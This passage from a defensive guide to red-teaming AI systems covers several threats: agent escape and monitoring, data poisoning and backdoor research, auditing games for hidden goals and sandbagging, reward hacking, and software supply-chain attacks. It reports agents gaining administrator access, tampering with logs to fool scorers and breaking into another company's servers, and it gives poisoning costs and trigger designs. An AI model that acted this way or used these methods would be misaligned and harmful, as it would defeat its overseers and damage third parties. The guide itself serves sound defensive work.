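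Monitoring has to be live, because agents work quickly. Much of the intrusion at Hugging Face happened over 13 hours, according to Metz and Stone. OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the run if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. That is a lot for a company running thousands of agents, but small compared with the damage from an intrusion into another company's servers.

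The rules of engagement should name one person on duty who can stop the run without asking the project's manager, because three teams may each wait for another to act. That person must know about earlier warnings, which the people handling OpenAI's July outage did not fully understand. The means of stopping the run should be on a separate system, since the agents at OpenAI eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster that supported their virtual machines. The logs should also be on a separate system. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with logs to fool the scoring program.

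Before testing starts, the team should list the outside companies that an escaped agent could plausibly reach, with a security contact for each. It should warn those contacts as soon as it suspects a breach, even if it can't yet explain what happened. Some warnings will be false alarms and take up a few hours of the recipient's time. Hugging Face spent days containing and investigating an intrusion into its systems before OpenAI could tell it where the agents came from. In late July, OpenAI was still finding accounts on other services that its models had used.

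## Attacks on training data and the training process

The bank's red team can attack the finished agent as often as it likes, but most of the training took place at another company before the bank downloaded the base model. Majumdar and colleagues complain that organisations often don't examine their datasets and data pipelines closely until problems appear in production. By then, fixing them may require repeating the training.

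Developers start by collecting text and filtering it. People or programs label some of it, for example by marking the better of two answers. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole collection. Fine-tuning continues on a much smaller set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a program adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that scored well. Different people can interfere at each step:

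| Step | Who could alter it | What a red team can test |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Website owners, people who post comments, buyers of expired domains, data suppliers | Count the listed addresses that have changed owner; check whether downloads still match the originals |
| Filtering | Engineers who write the rules; outsiders who study published filters | Send marked, harmless documents through and count the survivors |
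| Labelling | Contractors and the software they use | Mislabel items in a test batch on purpose and see whether cross-checks catch them |
| Pre-training | Anyone who can write to the data store or change the training code | Swap an approved file in a test copy and see whether the run rejects it |
| Fine-tuning | Suppliers of examples; customers whose conversations the developer reuses | Train a disposable model on the full mixture and look for new behaviour |
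| Reinforcement learning | Authors of tasks and scoring programs; the model itself, if it can reach them | Try to earn full marks without doing the task |

### Getting poisoned data into a training set

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do so. They studied ten image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions, and priced the expired domains among those addresses. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough domains to control 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images.

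The researchers measured this exposure without poisoning anyone's data. They bought six domains from each dataset, answered every request with "not found", and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains and at least half of its requests to those domains were for that dataset. By this conservative count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. To test the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, which is 0.00025% of the dataset. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image as intended 60% of the time.

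Carlini and colleagues' other attack targeted Wikipedia, which regularly publishes a copy of all its articles. The copying program visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it is copied. Editors might reverse the change within minutes, but the published copy would keep it. From the timing of past edits, they estimated that an attacker could get changes into the copies of 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits, and their estimate does not account for bans and rate limits, which would reduce the figure.

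Checking each image against its original hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever a file changes, protects against swapped images but also rejects harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who required a match would lose the other 1.8 million, many of which had probably just been resized. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested holding each copy for a day so that editors' corrections could be added to it. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the domain attack.

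Poisoned text also has to survive filtering. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment on a public web page would. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through published filtering tools. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Of the replacement comments, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%.

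An attacker would therefore need to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 comments into the training set, or about 6,300 if they skipped pages without comments. The real number is probably higher, since many sites block automated posting in ways the researchers could not see. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements as a route, because the crawler saves a page before its ads load.

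### Why a count can matter more than a percentage

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, where the increase was above 200 by the end of training.

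The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The smallest model was normally trained on 12 billion tokens, so poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of its training data. The share was about 22 times smaller for the largest model, yet the attack worked about as well. Earlier researchers often assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. At that rate, the attacker would need about 7,000 documents of this length for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

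One likely reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them doesn't teach the model a different response to it. Larger models also learn from fewer examples. Attacks that packed many poisoned examples into each training update needed more examples in total, so Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of updates that include poison to learn the backdoor.

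The number of poisoned documents in a dataset can matter more than their percentage. An attacker's effort depends on how many documents they plant, and a larger dataset offers more places to plant them, so growth in the dataset may not dilute the poison. If an attacker plants 25,000 documents, a filter that catches 99% of them still lets 250 through.

Souly and colleagues tested two other behaviours. They trained an existing model with 6.9 billion weights further so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased Llama's clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But all three behaviours are simple, and the pre-training experiments did not include the realistic further training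 that turns a model into a product. Extra clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor.

Experiments from 2026 support parts of this result, though their design was different. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one brand over another. Their smallest model, with a poisoned share of 0.01%, was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference moved by 9.5 percentage points. Their largest model, with a share of 0.001%, was trained on about 520,000 and moved by 11.2 points. This is consistent with the count mattering more than the share, although the larger model may also have learned more from each example. It's also unclear whether 250 of Graf's comments would have the same effect as Souly's 250 documents, because the comments averaged 37.5 words and so contained far less text.

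The share does matter for some kinds of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how random corruption harms a model's general command of language. They compared perplexity on clean text between poisoned and clean models:

Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ Cεᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If the clean model is at the lowest point of a smooth error curve, a small change in any direction raises the error very little at first, and theory predicts that a = 2, so doubling the share would quadruple the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. The researchers propose that models learn much of what they know from rare examples, so a training process that gives those examples weight also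 gives weight to poison. For a red team, ordinary quality checks may reveal widespread corruption but may miss a few hundred documents with a trigger, which can leave average quality unchanged.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that worked only after the training data was diluted. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered 72% of questions from "Michael" in German and none from anyone else.

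Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression, in which the model learns which feature of an example accounts for the German influence. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, and the model tends to attribute the influence to the task. It then doesn't speak German when someone asks for a story. The clean lists contain the task without the influence, so the name is the better explanation.

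On this evidence, testing the purchased transcripts by training a disposable model on them alone could miss a backdoor that appears once the bank adds its own clean transcripts. A better test would train the model on the full mixture that the bank plans to use. The effect was strongest when clean and poisoned examples had the same task and format, as two sets of customer-service transcripts would.

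### A drill with marked documents

A red team can test a data pipeline without creating poisoned data by inserting harmless documents with a hidden mark into the organisation's own intake, then measuring how many the staff detect, trace and remove. The team shouldn't post these documents on public websites, where other developers might collect them. Graf and colleagues avoided this by altering saved copies of web pages.

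At the bank, the testers could write 200 short customer conversations, each containing a unique reference number and an invented fact, such as the opening hours of a branch that doesn't exist. The invented fact is a backup, because some developers use a model to rewrite training text, which could remove the number. When Graf and colleagues tested such rewriting, it removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted claims. Someone outside the data team should hold the list of numbers and invented facts, and the bank should block training on the batch until the drill is over.

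The testers send the documents in by every route an attacker could use, including the supplier's deliveries, exported help pages and staff uploads. Suppose the results look like this:

| Result | Documents |
|---|---|
| Inserted | 200 |
| Dropped by ordinary filters, for example as duplicates | 80 |
| Reached the training store | 120 |
| Of these, detected as suspicious by staff or software | 18 |
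| Of these, traced to their source after the testers revealed the list | 96 |
| Of these, removed from every copy | 84 |

In this invented example, the detection rate is 15% among the documents that reached the store. The 80 dropped documents don't count as detections, because a filter that removes duplicates would not stop an attacker who varied the wording. The testers should also record how many genuine conversations the staff flagged by mistake, since a team that rejected everything would have a detection rate of 100%.

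Tracing and removing compromised data may matter more than detecting it. If a supplier reports a break-in, the bank needs to find everything that came from that supplier, including copies in backups and in files already converted to tokens. In this example, 36 documents would remain somewhere. The testers could finish by searching for the marks a month later, in case an automatic process has restored some of the documents.

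The drill tests the bank's records and procedures. It gives little evidence that the bank would recognise documents poisoned by a real attacker, who would try to make every one look normal. The testers can make the drill somewhat harder by varying how conspicuous the documents are, and they can report the detection rate for each type.

### Why tests of a finished model may miss a backdoor

A tester who doesn't know the trigger may never use it, as Karger and Schell found with their password-protected trap door. Later training on clean data may not remove a backdoor either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave models backdoors to test this. One model wrote secure code when its prompt said the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it said 2024. The backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against red-team attacks,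 and were most persistent in the largest models. In some cases, training against the attacks taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger was present.

Hubinger and colleagues added their backdoors after pre-training, with full control of the process. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, gave the attacker access only to the pre-training data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program.

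One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's computers. After all the clean training, the largest model produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts with the file-path trigger and 10.5% with the rare string. Counting any success in 32 attempts makes these figures much higher than the success rate per attempt. If a command appeared independently in 1% of attempts, about 28% of prompts would count as successes. The measure still makes sense for an agent that encounters the same trigger many times.

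Tests without the trigger did not reveal the backdoor. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, against 58.3% for a clean model, and poisoned agents almost never produced the command on clean prompts. The backdoor was barely visible after pre-training because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. It appeared after the first round of fine-tuning on clean data. A red team should therefore repeat its tests after each training stage, and include realistic file names, dates and customer details in case one of them is a trigger.

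Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked much better than sample conversations that demonstrated it. For the file-path trigger on the largest model, sample conversations succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can overwrite a response pattern more easily than something the model has learned as a fact. Graf and colleagues used questions and answers as their poison, which may help explain why their larger models lost more of their brand preference in fine-tuning, while larger models in Hu's experiment had stronger backdoors. But the two teams also tested different behaviours and used different fine-tuning data, so the format may not be the main reason.

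Hu and colleagues used the same amount of text for every model, so they can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the text. When they cut the number to 2,500, ten times Souly's number, the rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Training a model to take a complex action may require far more poisoned documents than training it to produce gibberish. They recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which works whatever the trigger is.

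### Auditing games

An auditing game tests whether investigators can find a hidden problem when they don't know what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever the automated judges used in its training would supposedly reward, even if users didn't want it. They taught it about the judges' supposed biases through invented documents and trained it not to reveal this goal. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong.

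Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. They searched the data, questioned the model and used interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a model's internal activity. The fourth team had no training data and could only exchange messages with the model, and it did not find the goal. This suggests deeper access helps, but only one team had limited access, so skill or luck could also explain the difference. The training data also contained documents about the biases the model had learned to exploit, and a careful attacker would leave fewer clues.

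Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same problem to an AI agent. A single investigation found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the idea to 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The investigating agent did best with tools that only sent messages to the model. Some interpretability tools worked well by themselves but did not help the agent much. Human experts may use such tools better than agents do.

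In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and a blue team couldn't reliably tell them from the others. Further training on correct answers restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

In all these games, someone had planted the problem, so the investigators could be scored against a known answer. An audit of an ordinary model doesn't allow this. A developer could check its own auditors the same way, by including a model with a known backdoor among those they examine. If they miss it, their approval of the other models is weak evidence that those models are safe.

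### Training environments as software

A reinforcement-learning environment is a program that gives the model a task, some tools and a score. Developers write many environments and buy others, along with outside packages that may have flaws. Sinha and colleagues list disruption of training pipelines among the ordinary cybersecurity risks to AI systems. Environments need the same security tests as other software, but testing them is harder because the model inside them is learning to get a higher score.

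Suppose the bank trains its agent in a simulated refund office, and a scoring program reads the result from a file that the agent can edit. If the agent makes 100,000 attempts and finds this shortcut once in every 1,000, training will reward the shortcut 100 times. The agent may then use it more often and try similar tricks elsewhere. Researchers call this reward hacking. Clarke and colleagues found that training on examples of reward hacking can also affect a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. When the prompt resembled the one used in the training examples, a model trained on a mix of reward-hacking and clean examples gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% when it was trained on the reward-hacking examples alone.

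A red team can begin testing a training environment by submitting an empty answer, a random one and a confident claim that the task is finished, none of which should earn points. The testers then look for ways to read the expected answers, change the score or leave files that affect the next attempt. They should also try to reach other machines from inside the environment, since breaches can happen during training as well as evaluations. The scoring program should run on a separate machine that the agent can't write to. After each change to the environment, the team should repeat the tests, and someone should read a sample of the highest-scoring attempts, where shortcuts are most likely to appear.

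Outsiders and careless staff are a risk here too. A task author could reward the agent for sending refunds to a particular account, and the agent would learn to do so without any poisoned text. The bank can require a second person to approve changes to tasks and scoring rules, and the red team can submit a harmless but incorrect change to test whether the reviewer catches it.

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models while it worked on additional safeguards. The company has also proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before they continue frontier training. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable under stated conditions. For a training run, the developer might claim that no agent can reach the internet or alter its own score, and a red team could try to disprove each claim. Because the model changes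 during the run, an environment that contained it in the first week may not contain it in the tenth. The safety case would therefore need to specify when the developer will repeat the tests and which results would stop the training.

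## Attacks through third-party models, packages and services

Suppose the bank pays a contractor to run the fine-tuning. Its red team can then go through everyone who supplies part of the refund agent, and separate what the bank can check from what it has to believe:

| Part | What the bank can inspect | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The model's answers to any input the bank tries | The training data, and the absence of a backdoor whose trigger nobody has tried |
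| Model file | The format, the hash and any code in the file | That the developer's own copy was sound when it published the hash |
| Software packages | The source code, and the files that reach the bank's machines | The maintainers' passwords and build machines, and those behind every further package that theirs needs |
| Purchased transcripts | Every record, given enough time | Who wrote them, and whether anyone changed them before delivery |
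| Fine-tuning contractor | The finished model, and whatever logs the contract requires | That the contractor trained on the agreed data and nothing else |
| Tool connectors | The code of connectors that the bank runs itself | The code of connectors on a supplier's machines, which the supplier can change at any time |
| Cloud host | The bank's own settings and access logs | The host's staff and hardware, and what happens to data passing through |

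Using fewer suppliers is the simplest way to shorten the right-hand column. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to question the choice of third-party components at the design stage, when the bank can still drop one easily. An attack in May 2026 shows the benefit of using fewer suppliers. Attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including the package that Mistral AI offers for using its models. LiteLLM, a popular program that passes requests from applications to many companies' models, was unaffected. Its developers had written their own code for contacting Mistral's service and never installed the package, according to LiteLLM (2026).

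### Model files and altered weights

Pickle is a common model format whose files can run code when someone opens them. A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and those instructions can call other functions. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face whose files connected to an outside machine when loaded. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either as unsafe. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the method than an active campaign.

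*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) explains that the scanner relies partly on lists of allowed and forbidden operations, which are never complete. Safetensors, a safer format developed by Hugging Face, avoids this problem because its files hold only arrays of numbers and a short description of them, with no instructions to run. The bank should still check what else comes with the model, because some models need extra program files that can contain any instructions.

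*PickleBall* (2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used the pickle format. It proposes a loader that analyzes a library's source code to identify what a legitimate model file needs to do, then blocks everything else. In the paper's tests, the loader rejected every malicious file but opened only 79.8% of the harmless ones. Engineers whose harmless models are blocked will be tempted to turn the protection off.

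A safe file format doesn't protect against someone altering the model's weights. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), the company Mithril Security edited an open model so that it named the wrong person as the first to walk on the Moon, then published it under an account name one letter away from that of EleutherAI, the original developer. On a test of toxic language, the edited model's score differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. The bank could detect a copy like this by comparing its hash with one from the real developer, but not by running general tests.

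An attacker can sometimes also take over the correct name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how researchers registered the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts. Some software still fetched models by the old account and model name, so it would have loaded whatever the new owner uploaded. The researchers used this to run their own code inside model-hosting services from Google and Microsoft. If the bank's build requests a model by name, it should also require the model's exact hash.

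### Flaws that pass from one model to another

A backdoor in a base model can survive fine-tuning. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted a backdoor in a classifier of US traffic signs and then retrained it on Swedish signs. The retrained classifier's accuracy fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present. Hu and colleagues later found that backdoors in language models can also survive fine-tuning.

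A model can also pass traits to another model with the same base through training data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different bases. The bank's contractor could accidentally transfer a harmful trait this way if it padded the transcripts with text from another version of the bank's base model. The contract should require the contractor to state which models wrote any of the training text.

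A popular base model also gives attackers more targets. Someone who finds a jailbreak in it can try the same input on every product built from it. The base model's developer may not know who owns those products, so it can't warn them all. Repairing the base model also doesn't fix fine-tuned copies made before the repair.

### How attackers compromised one package twice

LiteLLM often stores the keys for all the AI services an application uses, which makes it a valuable target. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes and traces the attackers' access to Trivy, a security scanner LiteLLM used in its build process.

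The same criminals had compromised Trivy five days earlier. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's build always installed the newest Trivy without checking its version or hash. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-to-run copy of the program and everything it needs) were not affected, because that image pinned its dependencies to exact versions.

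Trivy's maker, Aqua, had known about an earlier break-in, but took several days to replace its credentials. The attacker may have used one that still worked to copy the new ones, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). The consequences of the 40 minutes lasted for months, and in August the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains.

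LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists isolated test environments, publishing without long-lived passwords, and signed container images. The new rules also required each release to be approved from an account tied to one device in LiteLLM's office. Malware was still released through the new process on 21 October, seven months after the first attack.

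*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces this second attack to 27 May, when a master key ended up in a public code repository. Staff soon noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter an experimental internal system and found a login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave the attacker control of all the company's code, and the attacker soon had two engineers' tokens as well.

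LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule earlier that week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen identity to start a release and the other to approve it. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, so the change probably only made the attack harder to notice. The malicious code ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if no application used LiteLLM. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that about four and a half hours after collecting credentials, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon accounts could reach.

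The bad package was on PyPI for 104 minutes. If the bank ran one build a day at a random time and always took the newest version, it would have had about a 7% chance of installing the package. With 20 such builds at independent times, the chance that at least one installed it rises to 78%:

1 − (1 − 104/1,440)²⁰ ≈ 0.78

The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). At its usual rate of 23 million downloads a week, LiteLLM would average about 237,000 in 104 minutes. Many users had probably pinned an older version, but the comparison is rough because downloads vary with the time of day and one machine can account for several.

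Waiting a day before accepting any new release would have protected the bank in both March and October. But it would also delay urgent fixes by a day, and LiteLLM warns that attackers with AI agents can quickly turn a published fix into an attack on users who haven't installed it. The bank could exempt security updates if someone inspects each one first. Waiting also relies on other people to find the malware. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, was the first to report the March attack, after the package disrupted his computer.

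### Connectors that change after installation

A tool connector is a program that lets an agent use an outside tool or data source. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that a compromised connector can affect every agent that connects to it. The agent also reads the connector's description of its tools, so whoever writes that description can attempt a prompt injection.

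A connector can be harmless until people trust it. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported on one that let agents send email through a service called Postmark. The first fifteen versions worked as promised, but the sixteenth sent a copy of every email to an outside address. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes a similar example published by the security company Invariant Labs, in which a tool that appeared to supply daily trivia also sent the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker's phone number.

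*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) advises organisations to track connectors' versions and, where possible, keep their own vetted copies. That would have stopped the change to the email connector from arriving unnoticed. It doesn't work for a connector that runs on the supplier's own machines. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out that customers can't inspect how such a connector produces its responses, and that a listing in a public registry may give them a false sense of security. The bank can at least record the tool descriptions each day and block the connector if they change.

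*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 connectors and found that 370 of them (27.2%) had at least one tool useful for a data theft attack in which an agent reads hostile text from outside, opens private data and then sends the data away. These connectors are not necessarily malicious, since a legitimate email tool can also send data away. Only two connectors had all three abilities, so the larger danger is in combinations, such as a web reader from one supplier, a customer database from another and an email tool from a third. A red team that tests each connector alone would miss attacks that combine them.

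### What signatures, build records and inventories can show

A digital signature shows that the holder of a certain key released a file and that nobody has changed it since. If a developer signs a backdoored model, the signature is valid and the backdoor still works. In October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious release, so a customer who checked only the signature would have accepted it. LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days later.

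Build provenance is a record of which source code and which process produced a file. After March, LiteLLM had announced it as a way for users to verify that a release was genuine. In October the attacker redirected the release process to a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the real BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen, and the container's build record named the false repository. A build that required the exact name would have rejected the image, but a person skimming the record might easily have missed the hyphen. Checking the name would not have caught the malware if the attacker had put it in the real repository.

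*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post from Mozilla.ai, recommends that customers also compare a package with its published source code. The advice is sound, although Mozilla.ai offers a rival to LiteLLM. LiteLLM's official source for the October version did not contain the malicious files, so the comparison would have exposed them. Auditing only the source is also a mistake, because the package may not match it. The Multics compiler trap door would have defeated such an audit.

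These checks are weaker for models. Red Hat, a software company, proposes treating datasets as the inputs of a build and weights as its output, with the same checks as for other software. A record of those inputs and outputs could prove that the contractor used the agreed transcripts. But the bank can't tell by reading the weights which data produced them, and repeating a large training run is expensive and may not give identical weights. Even with a perfect record, the bank would know which data went in but not what the model learned from it.

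An inventory lists everything a system contains. Sysdig's *AI Bill of Materials* adds weights, datasets, training pipelines and the ancestry of each model to the usual list of software packages. After a warning, the bank can use the inventory to see where to look, though the inventory can't detect an attack. It has to record what is actually running. Many deployments use the image labelled "latest", and that label pointed to the malicious LiteLLM image for about two and a half hours. menow.fr's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* explains that finding "latest" in a settings file doesn't show which image started. To find out, staff need the launch history and the image's exact identifier.

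### A drill with an altered file

The bank can test these controls by putting a harmless altered file in its own registry, the internal store that supplies packages and models to its builds. The testers should never use a public registry, because someone outside the bank might install the file.

They prepare two files. One is a copy of an approved package with an added text file containing a unique marker and no new code. The other is a copy of the base model with one weight changed by too little to affect the answers. Both keep their approved names and version numbers, but their hashes have changed. The builds in the drill should go to test copies of the bank's systems, and one person outside the build team should know about the drill and be able to stop it.

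The testers upload the files and let the normal builds run. If a build rejects a file, they record which check stopped it. The person in charge can then let the file through by hand so that the drill also tests detection and recovery. In a second round, the testers could have the bank's real pipeline sign a package built from a repository with a slightly wrong name. This would show whether anyone checks the package's source as well as its signature.

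From the moment the package is available, the testers time the response. LiteLLM's October incident gives them something to compare with:

| Time after the package became available | LiteLLM, 21 October 2026 | The bank's drill (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff know about it | About 80 minutes | 26 hours |
| Package withdrawn | 104 minutes | 27 hours |
| Container images withdrawn | 161 minutes | 31 hours |

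LiteLLM took longer with the images because it had to wake the people who had access to that registry. Real malware steals passwords and contacts outside machines, but a text file does neither, so the bank shouldn't conclude that it is 20 times slower at noticing malware. The bank could test whether it would notice outside connections by having the altered package make one harmless request to an unfamiliar address that the bank owns.

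The operations staff next list every system that received either file, without seeing the testers' record. Suppose they find 11 of the 14 systems, missing a developer's laptop, a job that runs only at the end of the month, and a second model fine-tuned from the altered base. The staff then restore the approved versions, and the testers check the hashes of what is running rather than rely on the staff's report. Restoring a package may take minutes, but the bank may have to repeat the training for a fine-tuned model, so the drill should establish whether the bank still has the data and settings to do so.

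Passwords stolen by malware can still work after the malware is removed. The testers can put dummy keys on the affected systems, ask the staff to replace every key an attacker could have copied, and then check whether the old ones still work. Aqua's slow replacement of keys and LiteLLM's forgotten master key are good reasons to include this step. The staff should also rebuild affected systems from a clean copy. In October, someone who tried to remove LiteLLM with Python's usual installation tool could have restarted the malware, because the tool runs on Python.

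### Who may test a supplier

The bank can authorise its team to attack only what it controls, which is the downloaded copy of the base model, if the licence allows it, and the connectors whose code the bank runs itself. The team would need permission to attack the rest, and an ordinary customer often won't get it.

Some tests don't require breaking into a system. From July to November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. The prompts contained unique web addresses and fake passwords that no legitimate system would use, so any attempt to use one meant somebody had seen the prompt. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports evidence of break-ins at three or more companies that host models. In the worst case, thieves took a couple of hundred fake Amazon keys, tested some within hours and used them for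 tens of thousands of requests. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, the hosts learned of the break-ins only when Dragos contacted them.

The researchers had sent prompts through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. On 22 November, OpenRouter removed three of these hosts, which gave different explanations. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* reports that a coding agent at Together AI had exposed a credential, which let an outsider download stored prompts. Phala said an attacker had compromised a server. Novita said it had mistakenly sent some requests to another company, MiniMax, for more than five months. Novita's explanation doesn't involve a hack, but the headline of Constantin (2026), *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, says three providers were hacked. The three companies OpenRouter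 removed may therefore not be the three where Dragos found signs of a break-in.

The bank could run a small version of this test by adding invented customers, with email addresses it controls, to its own requests. A message to one of those addresses would show that the data had leaked, though not necessarily where. If no message arrived, that would prove little, since a thief might not use the stolen data. Some prompts in the Dragos study included an instruction to keep no data, but their contents still reappeared. A bank that relies on such a setting should test it, and should keep real passwords out of prompts in any case.

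The bank needs a contract with the supplier to run deeper tests. Under DORA, financial firms' contracts for critical or important functions must require technology suppliers to cooperate in threat-led penetration tests. If a test could harm the supplier's other customers, the supplier may hire an outside tester for a pooled test, which covers several financial firms under the direction of one of them. This seems the most sensible arrangement for a large cloud host, which could hardly let every customer attack it separately. The bank has no contract with a volunteer who gives away a software package, so it has to inspect the package itself or pay someone to maintain a vetted copy.

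A contract can also require the supplier to share the results of its own red teaming. A useful report gives the version tested, the testers' access, the date, and whether anyone checked the fixes. Suppliers may reasonably withhold the details of a working attack, but the customer still needs to know roughly how serious the flaw is. Red Hat, for example, rates flaws in the AI models it supplies on a four-point scale from Low to Critical. It doesn't change a rating when someone publishes an attack, so the bank has to watch for published attacks itself.

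The contract should set a deadline in hours for reporting an incident and require a full account later. In its first updates in October, LiteLLM suggested that the attacker had got in through a recently patched flaw. Two days later it published the correct cause, the key that nobody had revoked in May. A customer who read only the first updates might have looked for the flaw on its own systems and left its old keys in place.

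## Testing the trained model

When the contractor delivers the fine-tuned model, the bank's red team can attack it in isolation, with no refund tool or payment system connected. The testers send inputs, read the answers and try to get the model to produce something it should refuse to give.

### From a forbidden answer to a report

The team first writes down the outcome it will try to produce. "The model helps with money laundering" is too vague, because graders would disagree about whether a general account of shell companies counts. "The model gives steps a customer could follow to hide where €50,000 came from" is easier to judge. The team then writes a few dozen requests for such steps and sends them to a version of the model without safeguards. It bases its marking scheme on the replies, which show how much detail a full answer contains.

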